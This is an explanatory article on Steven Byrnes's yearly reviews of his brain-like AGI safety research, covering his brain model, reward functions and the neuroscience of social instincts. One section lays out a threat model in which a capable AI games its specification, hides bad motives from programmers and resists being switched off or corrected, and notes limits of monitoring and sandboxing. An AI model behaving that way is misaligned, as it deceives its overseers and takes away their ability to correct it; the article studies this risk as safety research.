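# Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews of his brain-like AGI safety research

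## Steven Byrnes's agenda and the yearly reviews

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He focuses on what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical kind that learns and acquires its motives by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes expects that somebody will build one, and he wants the programmers to have a workable way of giving it good motives before that happens. Since 2022 he has ended most years by publishing a review of his research and a plan for the next year.

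Byrnes has written four reviews, all with the main title *My AGI safety research*. The first dates from December 2022, and the others from 31 December 2024, 11 December 2025 and 4 December 2026. None covers 2023. Each opens with the same epigraph, a line often credited to the evangelist D. L. Moody about fearing success at something unimportant more than failure. The epigraph suits Byrnes's agenda because the agenda's value depends on a guess about technology that does not exist yet. In the first three reviews, he also asks readers to tell him if they think he should work on something else.

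In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes says he became interested in AGI safety in 2018 or 2019, as a hobby. He began blogging about it, soon focused on what would follow if future AGI worked the way the brain does, and taught himself neuroscience to find out. Grants in 2021 and 2022 let him do this full time. In the 2024 review he credits the money to Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and to the Centre for Effective Altruism's Donor Lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and a draw decides who directs the total. Since August 2022, Jed McCaleb, a technology entrepreneur, and the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, have funded him. Byrnes describes the job as mostly independent reading and research.

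The reviews are short and assume a lot of background. The fullest statement of what Byrnes believes is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of 15 blog posts from 2022. Late in 2021, he was writing a technical post and noticed that its subject was a detail that depended on many of his own beliefs and terms, which no reader would know. He started a background section, which grew into the series and took up almost all his working time until May 2022. One post covers definitions and motivation, six cover neuroscience, and the other eight apply the neuroscience to AGI. Byrnes revised the series in 2024 and again in January 2026. Between those revisions, he turned it into a 200-page preprint after hearing from people who would not or could not cite blog posts.

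In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes's test case for AGI is a system that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention. A machine that can do everything human societies do would pass this test, and Byrnes thinks of it less as a tool than as a new intelligent species.

In the 2025 review, Byrnes says his reasons for worry have not changed since he was a hobbyist in 2019. He thinks human intelligence gets its power from one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He considers this algorithm different from large language models (LLMs) and more powerful. In his view, nobody yet knows how it works, but someone will either reverse-engineer it or invent something close to it, and AGI and superintelligence will follow.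 If LLMs can reach general intelligence without any such algorithm, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety, a point conceded in a largely admiring essay in the magazine Asterisk.

### Two subsystems

All the reviews assume that the brain divides into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. As Byrnes recaps in the post *Two subsystems*, the term covers any machine-learning algorithm that starts from random settings and any memory system that starts out empty. He places more than 90% of the human brain in the first group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. It consists of the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala, the cerebellum and some smaller areas. On this view, a newborn's cortex does almost nothing useful, and over the years it learns to handle vision, language, movement and planning.

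Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the "plasticity" of self-help books. Plasticity means only that something in the brain changes durably under certain conditions, and Byrnes compares it to a variable in a computer program. A video game stores the player's health and inventory in such variables, but nobody would say the game is learning. Parts of the brain outside the Learning Subsystem can therefore be plastic too.

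Those remaining parts, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, make up the Steering Subsystem. Genes specify what it does. Byrnes borrows the term "business logic" from software engineering, where it refers to the many specific rules a company needs to operate, such as attaching one form if a client has more than 100,000 euros and another if the client lives in Belarus. A body needs similar rules, such as raising goosebumps when it is cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones when it has to vomit. The Steering Subsystem also has its own senses. The Asterisk essay gives the example of the superior colliculus, a largely innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

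The most important of these rules for Byrnes's purposes are the innate drives, such as that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. He thinks they are the brain's equivalent of a reward function. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, and the reward function is the rule that computes that number. For AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the 2010s, it amounted to plus one for a win. The brain's version is far longer and more miscellaneous.

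Byrnes believes that the brain runs a variant of actor-critic, model-based RL that nobody in AI has invented yet. "Model-based" means that the system learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan, whereas a simpler learner only repeats what was rewarded before. "Actor-critic" means that one component chooses what to do or think while another estimates how much reward will result. So Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have more in common with the programs that mastered Atari games and Go than with today's chatbots, at least when it comes to giving it the right motives.

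In the post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes describes this division as a hypothesis that is central to how he thinks the brain works. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would reject it because they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins on his side. O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has endorsed a learning-from-scratch cortex in an interview. Hawkins separates an "old" brain from a "new" one, and Byrnes guesses that he would agree with most of the hypothesis.

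The Asterisk essay cites some indirect evidence for the theory. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions into those regions and left the cortex as a generic learner. But it does not show that the cortex starts blank, since a region with few cell types could still have a good deal of innate wiring. The essayist calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

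### From hunger to a plan

Crude innate drives lead to specific human wants, such as wanting cake, even though no gene encodes a desire for cake. Byrnes shows how this happens in the series with the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He once ate a slice and would like another.

The first ingredient is a model of the world. By the time Byrnes tasted the cake, his cortex had been building one for decades, with cakes, bakeries, birthdays and relatives in it. None of its entries had a label that could have been written into his genes in advance. He describes the contents as countless items of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". When he tasted the cake, the innate drive to eat when hungry produced a reward, and credit assignment flagged as good whatever in the model seemed responsible. From then on he wanted prinsesstårta, a desire he was not born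 with and that someone who had never encountered the cake would not have.

The flag still has effects later, when no cake is in sight. Each thought has what Byrnes calls valence, a signal that roughly tracks how likely the good thing is if events go the way the thought supposes. Thoughts with high valence tend to persist and lead to action, while others give way to new thoughts. Suppose that, as his birthday approaches, he considers dropping a hint to his family in a blog post. His model of the world links hints to presents and presents to cake, so the idea has high valence and he acts on it, even if no hint has ever got him a cake before. A rule about eating has thus led to a plan that takes weeks and depends on influencing what other people think.

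One critic, in an Effective Altruism Forum post about social agency, doubts this and thinks Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering some, and is doing very little planning from a model of the world. This is plausible for ordering a cake, which many people do out of custom, but less so for planting hints in technical blog posts, where there is unlikely to be a custom to learn. The disagreement matters because much of Byrnes's worry about AGI concerns systems that invent plans nobody taught them. If people do this less than he supposes, he has weaker reasons to expect it of a machine built to work the same way.

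The example also shows how different a reward function and a desire can be. The drive stays the same for life, but what a person ends up wanting also depends on everything that has happened to them. Likewise, an AGI's goals form as it learns, from both its reward function and its environment, so a programmer who writes the reward function does not specify those goals directly.

Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the wish for justice or friendship, come directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem, and he gives several reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The first is that if the reward function of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. The second is that a cortex that only predicts its sensory inputs can learn what is the case, but Byrnes agrees with Hume that no amount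 of "is" yields an "ought". These two arguments show at most that motives need some innate source. They leave open whether kindness has its own drive or grows out of the drives for food, warmth and safety. The third reason bears more directly on this question. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, much as others orchestrate aggression. Byrnes expects the same of humans, though that is an extrapolation.

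### The slot in the source code

If Byrnes is right and someone builds a brain-like AGI, its source code will have a slot labeled "reward function", where the programmers can put any code that runs fast enough. He uses this picture in the series, in his talks and in the 2024 review, and he repeated it nearly word for word a year later, because it is his answer to the question of how blog posts about the hypothalamus could affect software.

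Byrnes claims that programmers will not know what reward function to write. Some candidates are plainly bad, such as a reward for whatever makes a bank balance grow, and others look good until someone thinks them through. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that no candidate is obviously good, and that the wrong choice would give an AGI as indifferent to human welfare as a callous sociopath. The reward function need not ensure safety by itself, since programmers also choose the training environment and can monitor the system while it runs, but he regards it as a very large part of any solution.

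RL researchers have never known in advance which reward function will work, so they have always relied on trial and error. They try an obvious one and look at what the system does. If it scores points without doing the task, which the field calls specification gaming, they switch it off, change the code and run it again. Byrnes expects the builders of brain-like AGI to do the same while their systems are weak, and he expects the results to be impressive and profitable.

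Byrnes thinks that at some level of capability, the loop stops working and begins to fail catastrophically. In the reviews, he treats this as common knowledge among safety researchers and doesn't argue for it. He gives his two-part argument in the series.

The first is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it. People want AI that finds solutions they would not have thought of. But Byrnes sees no principled difference between meeting a specification cleverly and meeting it through a loophole, so a system good at one will be good at the other. An AI asked for a file of code without memory leaks could return an empty file, which technically meets the request. Language models mostly avoid such tricks. Byrnes thinks this is because they learned mainly by imitating people, and that a brain-like RL agent would not learn that way.

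Loopholes alone would only mean more rounds of debugging, but the second part of the argument is that a capable system has reason to avoid being debugged. Whatever an agent wants, if it cares how the world will be in a few months, it has reason to keep its options open, which includes staying switched on and keeping its present desires. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A weak system with the wrong motives misbehaves openly, whereas a strong one can work out that misbehaviour will lead to a rewrite. If asked whether it has people's interests at heart, it will say yes, as a well-meaning system would, so the programmer sees no fault to correct until the system is able to resist correction, when there may be no chance to try again.

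Byrnes does not think that instrumental convergence is inevitable. It comes from preferences about the future, and one could try to build an AGI without them. His main objection is that such a system would get little done, and a less careful competitor would build one with them. The case against trial and error therefore rests partly on a claim about competition, and it would be weaker if governments or firms could restrain one another.

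He also doubts the obvious ways of rescuing the loop. He said on the podcast that tests in a sealed environment are worth doing but can reveal only so much. He supports interpretability research, which tries to read a system's thoughts from its internal workings, but warns against relying on it. Careful study of one entry in a brain-like AGI's world-model might or might not succeed, and there would be millions of entries, which would keep changing as the system learned. A firm that kept pausing its AGI to check them would fall behind one that did not. He accepts restricting what an AGI can do, for example by denying it internet access, only as an extra layer of protection. The remaining option is to give the system good motives in the first place.

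This leaves a rather narrow route by which his work could make a difference. Brain-like AGI has to arrive, and its developers have to notice in time that their usual method is about to fail. They must then search the research literature and find a reward function that works. Byrnes is trying to supply that reward function. He acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that developers might ignore a sound plan in favour of their own ideas, and that callous, profit-making AGIs might slowly outcompete the decent ones.

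The same reasoning explains which parts of the brain he studies. A better understanding of the cortex might help someone build AGI sooner, which Byrnes does not want. The hypothalamus and brainstem help explain why people are sometimes kind but have little to do with intelligence, so he can publish his findings about them with less worry. Humans are also the only available example of a brain-like intelligence that sometimes cares about others for their own sake. When he wrote his first review, at the end of 2022, he could not yet explain how that caring works.

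## The 2022 review: a research question without an answer

Byrnes published his first review on 14 December 2022. Its main subject is an open problem in neuroscience, namely which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem underlie human social and moral instincts, and how they work. He uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions and drives that give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness. In his Foresight Institute talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he framed the question as what reward function, combined with life experience, would make somebody want revenge, or want to hang out with the cool kids.

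Byrnes hopes to find something like the cells that respond to undernourishment, and to explain the social drives just as definitely. He describes those cells in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the post on which the 2022 project builds. When the body is short of food, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He does not expect to find one circuit for compassion and another for fairness. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his introductory series, he warns that innate circuits need not match the English words for emotions one for one.

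### The symbol grounding problem

In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes uses an example to explain why social instincts are so puzzling on his theory. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you will probably feel something at once, and what you feel depends on who Xiu is to you. You might feel something quite different if Jun named Fang instead. The reaction starts in the Steering Subsystem, but what you know about these people is in the cortex's unlabeled model of the world. The theory therefore has to explain how the right entries in that model set off the right innate reaction, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem.

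The genes cannot wire the neurons for Xiu to the right circuit, because no neurons stood for Xiu when the brain formed. If the brain learns the connection, a full explanation must also identify the source of the signal that indicates to the learning algorithm when it is right. The layout of the cortex helps a little, since some areas deal mainly with sound and others with sight, so an innate circuit could have some information about what kind of data a pattern contains. But that would not distinguish the news about Xiu from the news about Fang, because both are built from the same kinds of data.

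Byrnes admits that one could instead conclude that the problem has no solution and that the cortex therefore doesn't learn from scratch. He doesn't believe this, but the possibility means that his project also tests the learning-from-scratch theory it is based on. If years of searching turned up no plausible way to ground learned concepts, those who think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex would have a stronger case.

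Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) describe much the same puzzle in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*. A beaver raised in a human home built a "dam" there out of household items, though nobody had taught it to build and its genes could not have contained a description of those items. The researchers then solved a toy version of the problem. They showed a small neural network about two million unlabeled images of letters, with the pixels scrambled, that spelled out text from Wikipedia. The network had to detect the word "fnord" in new images. Its only innate knowledge of English was a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter, plus a figure for how often "fnord" would appear in the test. It reached over 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

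So a designer can attach a built-in response to a concept without knowing what form it will take in the learner, if they know how it relates to other concepts. Byrnes needs more than this, because although English spelling is stable enough to record in a table in advance, no gene can encode the difference between Xiu and Fang.

His own approach starts from crude detectors that the Steering Subsystem already has. The symbol grounding post uses imprinting in geese as a practice case. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes supposes that a simple image processor in the gosling's brain responds to anything vaguely mother-like. During those three hours, the processor sends a teaching signal to a predictor in the Learning Subsystem, which learns to fire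 at whatever the gosling is looking at. The predictor is then fixed permanently. It sends its output to the Steering Subsystem along a genetically specified line, so evolution can attach a reward to that output, for instance for staying close to the object. The innate circuit doesn't have to interpret the gosling's model of the world, because it receives only this one signal.

Byrnes had not read deeply about imprinting, and he offers the sketch only as plausible. One reader of the post pointed out that the gosling keeps learning, and if its representation of its mother changes, a frozen predictor will slowly lose track of her. The reader was thinking of AGI, whose concepts might change a great deal as it learns. Byrnes replied that this might not be a problem in practice, but doubted that anyone could fix it directly if it were. A predictor that kept training itself on its own confident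 guesses might continue to recognise the mother, or might drift until it responded to noise.

Imprinting doesn't explain the reaction to Xiu either. A crude detector can respond to a face or a voice, but Xiu is not in the room, and the reaction depends on her opinion. In 2022 Byrnes already suspected that the missing ingredient was a brief, involuntary echo of the other person's feeling in one's own brain, but he didn't propose this in detail until 2024.

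### What would count as an answer

Byrnes wants an answer in the form of pseudocode, a human-readable outline of a program's steps. In the 2024 review and *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a post from the same year, he adds that the answer should fit how people behave, including in everyday life. It should also make sense as a product of evolution and come with an account of how neurons carry it out.

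Envy is a candidate social instinct that Byrnes later came to doubt was one. It was the opening example in the 2022 version of the symbol grounding post, which still contains a deliberately oversimplified rule for it: if I am not happy and become aware that someone else is, issue a negative reward. A child who sees Sally with a juice box starts thinking about juice and is frustrated at having none. The child might feel the same in front of an empty shop shelf after the juice factory has burned down, when there is nobody to envy. If so, envy is ordinary frustration that happens to involve another person, and it needs no rule of its own.

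In 2024 he replaced envy as his example with the drive to feel liked or admired, which he is "quite sure" exists. People could in principle learn to seek admiration because it brings benefits, but Byrnes says he would be much happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure government official does, even if the official could do more for him. Young children also crave admiration when it gets them nothing, and some psychopaths seem not to want it at all. He thinks differences this large look more like differences in sensitivity to pain than like a learned habit, since nearly everyone learns a habit as useful as scratching an itch with their fingernails. These observations make an innate drive likely but don't prove it, because people can keep a learned taste long after it has stopped being useful. The change of example also shows how early the project was in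 2022, when Byrnes did not know how the instincts worked and, by his own later judgment, was wrong about which ones he could be sure of.

### Two arguments for the project

Byrnes gives two reasons why an answer would help with AGI safety, which he calls the modest argument and the bolder argument. The modest one concerns a science that does not exist yet. He hopes that researchers will one day be able to make predictions of this form:

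innate drives (X) + life experience (Y) → what the adult is trying to do (Z)

For an AGI, X is the reward function, Y is the training environment, and Z is what the trained system ends up wanting. If neuroscientists knew the human X exactly, every human life would be a worked example of how X and Y lead to Z, because people can already observe a good deal about how others grew up and what they want. Byrnes warns that predicting Z would still be very hard with such examples, and claims only that having them is better than having none.

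*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, explains why Byrnes starts with the drives. He thinks an adult's learned brain is far too complex to understand directly, whereas the circuits that steered the learning are relatively simple. Still, human examples would cover only a small part of what programmers need to know. People's experiences differ greatly, but they share most of their innate drives, apart from unusual cases such as psychopathy. Studying people could therefore teach researchers more about the effects of changing Y than of changing X, but programmers will be writing X.

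Byrnes's bolder argument is that AGI developers could borrow ideas from human social instincts. *Two paths forward* contrasts two ways of making an AGI safe. Developers of a "controlled AGI" decide what it should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to make it want that. Developers of a "social-instinct AGI" do not know its specific goals, but trust it because those goals grew out of drives like the ones that sometimes lead people to act altruistically. Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both approaches and thinks each could borrow from the other, but he is more optimistic that the social-instinct approach is feasible, because kind people exist and nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

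He firmly opposes copying all the instincts, because he does not want AGIs with teenage angst, bloodlust or a drive to gain status at others' expense. Removing these may be difficult if the good instincts depend on them. In the January 2026 revision of *Two paths forward*, he thinks compassion for friends can be separated from the enjoyment of others' suffering, but he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess".

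Even an ideal set of instincts would not be enough, because the same instincts lead to different results under different conditions. An AGI will probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and it will be able to alter itself more easily than a person can. Byrnes thinks raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, but not if it lacked them, just as affection does not turn a wolf or a chimpanzee into a person. It would also be slow. If the hardware could run a brain-like system at a thousand times human speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week, unless the training required thousands of hours of conversation with people, who talk at the normal rate. A team that insisted on raising its AGI this way would fall behind one that did not. He wonders whether an AGI could learn most of what it needs by watching videos, which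 developers can speed up.

These differences weaken the most attractive argument for social-instinct AGI, that people with such instincts are often decent and so the AGI will be too. This would follow only if the AGI fell within the human range in every respect. Byrnes is almost certain that it won't, since neuroscientists are also unlikely to identify every relevant circuit, and an AGI might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a human skull could hold. The extra neurons don't reassure him, because he sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness. He gives the examples of two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was by all appearances kind, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers contemptible. To trust an AGI outside the human range, developers would have to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. This is the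 same science of X, Y and Z, so the bolder plan works only if the modest one makes a lot of progress.

### The work of 2022

After finishing the introductory series in May, Byrnes did little research until the end of the summer. He caught up on postponed tasks, attended two conferences, moved to Astera and took a holiday, and everyone in his family had COVID. He estimates that for the rest of the year he spent about 45% of his time on the social-instincts project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach.

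He describes the other research as scattered. Much of it was emails and comments on other people's posts, and he also began publishing posts about what happens after someone deploys an AGI, including whether it would be conscious and whether defenders could keep up with attackers. He had not worked out whether an AGI raised in virtual reality would still regard that world as the real one after its release. He finds outreach stressful and thinks others are better at it, but he makes an exception for neuroscientists. In October, for example, he discussed the series on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022).

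He justified the large share for the main project partly by saying that it was neglected. Other people were applying neuroscience to AI safety, and a group called AIntelope was studying the same general problem by very different methods, but he believed nobody else was working on this puzzle. He was sure that no one else in AGI safety cared about what neuropeptide receptors in the lateral septum, a small region deep in the forebrain, contribute to the brain's algorithms. He also argued that the problem must be solvable in principle, since the brain contains a solution and he "merely" had to find it. This is true, but it does not mean that anyone can find the solution with the available data and instruments, as his own plan of work shows.

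The plan has four steps, which he labels A to D:

- **A:** Think up plausible theories of how social instincts might work, and write them as pseudocode.
- **B:** Read the literature on the socially relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and on how they connect to other areas such as the striatum.
- **C:** Try to match the theories to the literature, and repeat.
- **D:** If more than one theory survives, work out which experiments would decide between them, and somehow get them done.

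In the second half of 2022, Byrnes worked almost entirely on B. He read about the hypothalamus, the amygdala and neighbouring regions, and found mistakes in the neuroscience half of the series he had just finished. He says he had marked nearly all of the mistaken passages as especially speculative, and that none of the errors changes anything important about AGI safety. He was mostly proud of having found them. By December he thought A and C deserved more of his time.

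He had not yet started on D and had a "looming suspicion" that it would prove intractable. Most of what neuroscientists know about social circuits in the hypothalamus comes from rodents. If human social instincts differ from those of rats in important ways, someone would have to do the decisive experiments on people, and Byrnes suspected that these are impossible. The hypothalamus is small and deep in the brain, so ordinary scans cannot easily show what it is doing. He also complained that the neuroscientists who think most about algorithms tend to prefer to study the cortex.

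If D fails, Byrnes thinks that several plausible theories would still be much better than none. How much better depends on how developers use them. A theory that is wrong about the brain might still suggest a good reward function. But the main reason to trust a reward function taken from humans is that it has already produced kind people, and that reason applies only if humans actually have that reward function. Without experiments, developers would have several candidates and no good way to choose between them, and Byrnes expects trial and error in this field to become catastrophic.

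Byrnes begins the section of his 2022 review on how social instincts work with "I still don't know." His reading had given him a better sense of what to look for and where, and he felt he was making steady progress. He was happy with how he had divided his time since the summer and planned to continue that way in 2023.

### Two exchanges with readers

A commenter asked whether Byrnes would publish everything he found, since some of it might make AI more socially capable or raise the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Byrnes expected to publish, because he thinks social instincts add little to ability. He replied that high-functioning sociopaths lack the usual instincts but can still be charming and manipulative, because they can understand people without sharing their feelings, as a mechanic understands an engine. He saw a small chance that a full explanation would reveal something about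 how the brain's learning algorithm works, which could help people build AGI sooner. In that case, he would leave out the dangerous part and publish as much of the rest as he could.

The reader was more worried that a careless developer would take a published reward function, assume that nothing else was needed, and create an AGI that cares about people in some horribly distorted way. Byrnes answered that, whether or not he publishes anything, he thinks developers will find obvious ways to give an AGI motives with "some vague distorted relationship" to human values, so they had better understand what they are doing. He mostly disagrees with the many safety researchers who expect an AGI built without such knowledge to have goals unrelated to people, as in the standard example of a machine that only makes paperclips. Anyone who thinks that outcome more likely has less reason to accept his argument,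 because for them a half-understood set of human instincts could turn an indifferent AGI into a cruel one. Byrnes conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the balance of risks.

The other exchange concerned whom an AGI with human instincts would be kind to. In *All of Decaeneus's Comments + Replies*, Decaeneus observed that people feel less empathy for creatures less like themselves. They feel a lot for other humans, less for apes, less again for the mammals they farm by the billion, and almost nothing for microbes. If the rule is to be nice to others in proportion to their similarity to oneself, an AGI that followed it would be nice to other AGIs, but might care as little about humans as people do about microbes.

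Byrnes doubted that similarity is part of the rule. Dogs can be friendly to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He suggested that people are fond of elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move. He guessed that the brainstem applies simple tests to sensory input. Its face detector, for instance, seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. He thought it would be easy to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting, because its programmers could replace such a test with an ordinary image classifier and make it respond to whatever they liked.

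This deals with the fear that an AGI could feel sympathy only for other AGIs, but it does not fully explain the farm animals. Pigs and calves have faces, and many people find them cute, but most of those people still eat them. Choosing what triggers sympathy is easier than ensuring that sympathy outweighs the AGI's other desires when they conflict. Byrnes raised other difficulties, including that adult social emotions might develop only after many conversations with real people, and that deleting envy might spoil the other social emotions. The trigger would also have to be precise, because he considers an AGI that feels compassion for microbes or teddy bears as serious a problem as one that feels none for people.

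## 2023 and 2024: a missed review, then a proposed mechanism

Byrnes published no review at the end of 2023. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he explains the gap only by saying "I guess I skipped it last year", so his dated posts are the best guide to his 2023 work. At the end of 2022, he had decided to spend less time reading about the hypothalamus and more time inventing theories and checking them against the literature. *A Theory of Laughter*, from August 2023, fits that plan. It also covers play, and he still cites it as a simple example of the kind of pseudocode he wants. In December 2023, he published a five-part series on valence, the signal that makes a thought attractive or unattractive.

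Byrnes already suspected that most social instincts depend on a brief echo of another person's feelings in one's own brain, which he calls a transient empathetic simulation. According to the 2024 review, two obstacles kept him from getting further. He could not name one specific instinct in which a particular echo set off a particular reaction, with results that made sense in daily life and for evolution. He was also confused about how a brain could do this at all.

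### The wish to be admired

Byrnes made his first progress in the fourth valence post, *Valence & Social Status* (December 2023). He proposed that people have an innate "status drive", which makes believing that others think well of you rewarding in itself. In his account, your brain briefly simulates how someone feels when they think about you, and if you imagine that they find the thought pleasant, you do too. He called this his first good example of an instinct that depends on empathetic simulation.

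One reader argued that social status does not consist of other people's good feelings. Powerful people such as Barack Obama have high status even among those who dislike them, while a helpful student whom the whole class likes may have little. Another reader raised an objection closer to Byrnes's second obstacle, writing that the hard-wired part of the brain has no input that could distinguish such a thought from any other, and so has no way to reward it. Byrnes replied that he hoped to prove the reader wrong with a detailed model in the near future, and it took him eleven months to produce one.

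The same reader reported feeling no emotions about status. Byrnes answered that innate drives differ in strength from person to person. His own children, for example, seem to feel almost no desire to eat when they are hungry, and just get crankier. Someone could likewise have the status circuit but with output too weak to make a noticeable difference. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a person who lacks the feeling no longer counts as evidence against the drive.

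In January 2024 Byrnes added a note that the post was at best a small piece of the puzzle. He spent February reading about social status and published two posts on it in March. *Social status part 1/2* describes everyday life as full of small negotiations, such as friends choosing a restaurant or a couple settling whose turn it is to talk, usually without anyone admitting to a conflict. *Social status part 2/2* covers status in general. Byrnes came to think that people seek status because of at least two innate drives and learned strategies. A drive to feel liked or admired would lead them to seek prestige, and a drive to feel feared would lead them to seek dominance.

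In June he replaced the December post with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. To explain "liking / admiring", his own phrase, Byrnes describes Beth, a teenage fan who meets the pop singer Alice. Beth listens eagerly to everything Alice says and compliments her sincerely, though she will never see Alice again and has nothing to gain. Liking / admiring someone does not require approving of them. Byrnes says he could feel it towards Genghis Khan while knowing that Khan was responsible for tens of millions of deaths.

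The post gives a recipe for the drive. Suppose you imagine a man called Tom thinking about you. The reward you get is roughly

reward = k × v

where v is how good you imagine Tom feels about that thought, and k grows with how much you like or admire Tom. If you imagine that he thinks badly of you, v is negative and the thought is unpleasant. What counts is the opinion you imagine, which can be wildly wrong. One of Byrnes's children would beg to tell him about discoveries in the video game Zelda. However often Byrnes said he was not impressed, the boy was delighted to have shared them and came back the next day.

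Byrnes also supports the claim that the drive is innate with an argument about sociopaths. He thinks some of them get by socially on learned strategy alone, so they show how people would behave without the drive. Sociopaths are known for seeking pity, which is a good way to get favours but a poor way to be admired. Most people seek pity much less, perhaps because they want admiration for some reason other than its usefulness. Byrnes introduces the argument with a "maybe", and his evidence is thin, since he draws only on a book by the psychologist Martha Stout and two people he has known.

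In mid-2024, the post described one drive specifically enough for Byrnes to look for it in the brain. In June 2026, he told readers that they probably shouldn't bother with the post, since his later work on what he calls Approval Reward had superseded it.

### Telling someone else's feelings from your own

The second obstacle was harder. When Zoe yells at you, your cortex briefly represents her anger and sends a weak anger signal down to the hypothalamus and brainstem. It would send the same signal if you imagined yourself getting angry next week. Evolution presumably favored different reactions in the two cases, but nothing in the signal indicates whose anger it is. Byrnes noticed this problem within about his first 50 hours of teaching himself neuroscience in 2019, and estimates that he has mentioned it in writing dozens of times since.

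In April 2024 he published his first plausible answer, *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*. He argued that the brainstem tracks the point in nearby space that you are attending to, which can move several times a second. This would explain the fear of heights with a simple innate rule that raises the heart rate and produces a tingling sensation when attention is far below the body. It could also explain how the brainstem recognises someone else's anger, since the point is in your own body when you notice your own feelings and where the other person is when you notice theirs.

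That June, in reply to a reader, he used the idea to explain how you could lie in bed and enjoy the thought that Zoe would be proud of you. You would have two thoughts within a fraction of a second, one about Zoe from your own point of view and one simulating her opinion of you. A small group of cells would recognise the pair by where attention went, then roughly multiply your regard for her by hers for you. He said he was not at all confident in this, and by September he had dropped it. He still believes that the brainstem tracks where attention goes, but no longer that it uses this to recognise an empathetic simulation. He also kept the April proposal's set of innate detectors that respond to people.

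In the 2024 review, Byrnes describes many of the leads he followed that year as mostly dead ends, though he learned a lot. One grew into *Intuitive Self-Models*, an eight-part series with posts on trance, multiple personality, spiritual awakening, hallucinated voices and the feeling of free will. He also used the series in his theory of social instincts, which depends on shifts of attention too brief to notice. He argues in the series that the cortex can call up its own activity from half a second earlier, so people cannot easily tell by introspection what they were attending to at a given instant.

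### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that brains become empathetic without any special circuit, which would make all this work unnecessary. A brain cannot try every situation to find out which are rewarding, so it has to generalise from those it has experienced. A good model of the world represents "I am eating" and "Ahmed is eating" in similar ways, because eating is much the same whoever does it. A brain that has learned to value the first will therefore tend to value the second, even if its innate drives are entirely selfish. Millidge thinks evolution has often had to reduce this natural empathy, for instance towards rivals.

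Byrnes replied in October 2024 with *Against empathy-by-default*, in which he compares tofu and feta. Both are foods, they look alike and you can pick up either with a fork, but an adult's opinion of one has no effect on their opinion of the other. They taste different, so the brain learns to value them separately. Similarly, you taste tofu and feel full when you eat it, but not when someone else does. A brain that can learn to distinguish tofu from feta can surely learn to distinguish these two situations.

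Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's argument. A baby who likes hugs might at first enjoy seeing someone else get one, but would soon learn that other people's hugs don't feel like anything. The overlap in concepts lasts longer, because thinking "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" will always activate some of the same neurons, since both thoughts involve happiness. Byrnes believes that this overlap doesn't motivate anyone by itself, but that evolution could build a mechanism on it.

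One reader suggested that children might learn to care about others because they depend on them, so that other people's well-being predicts their own. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change, and that nobody who grows up forbidden to drive goes on thinking that driving is bad for them. The reader replied that kindness, unlike a driving ban, still benefits people as adults. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it explains only why people would be kind when they benefit from it, and Byrnes wants to know why they sometimes care when they don't benefit.

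People also tense their stomachs when they see somebody else get hit there, which is harder for him to explain. He thinks the brain doesn't unlearn this because a needless flinch does almost no harm. He also estimates that the brain uses some 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to flinch, so it can make finer distinctions between thoughts. He doesn't say how he arrived at that figure.

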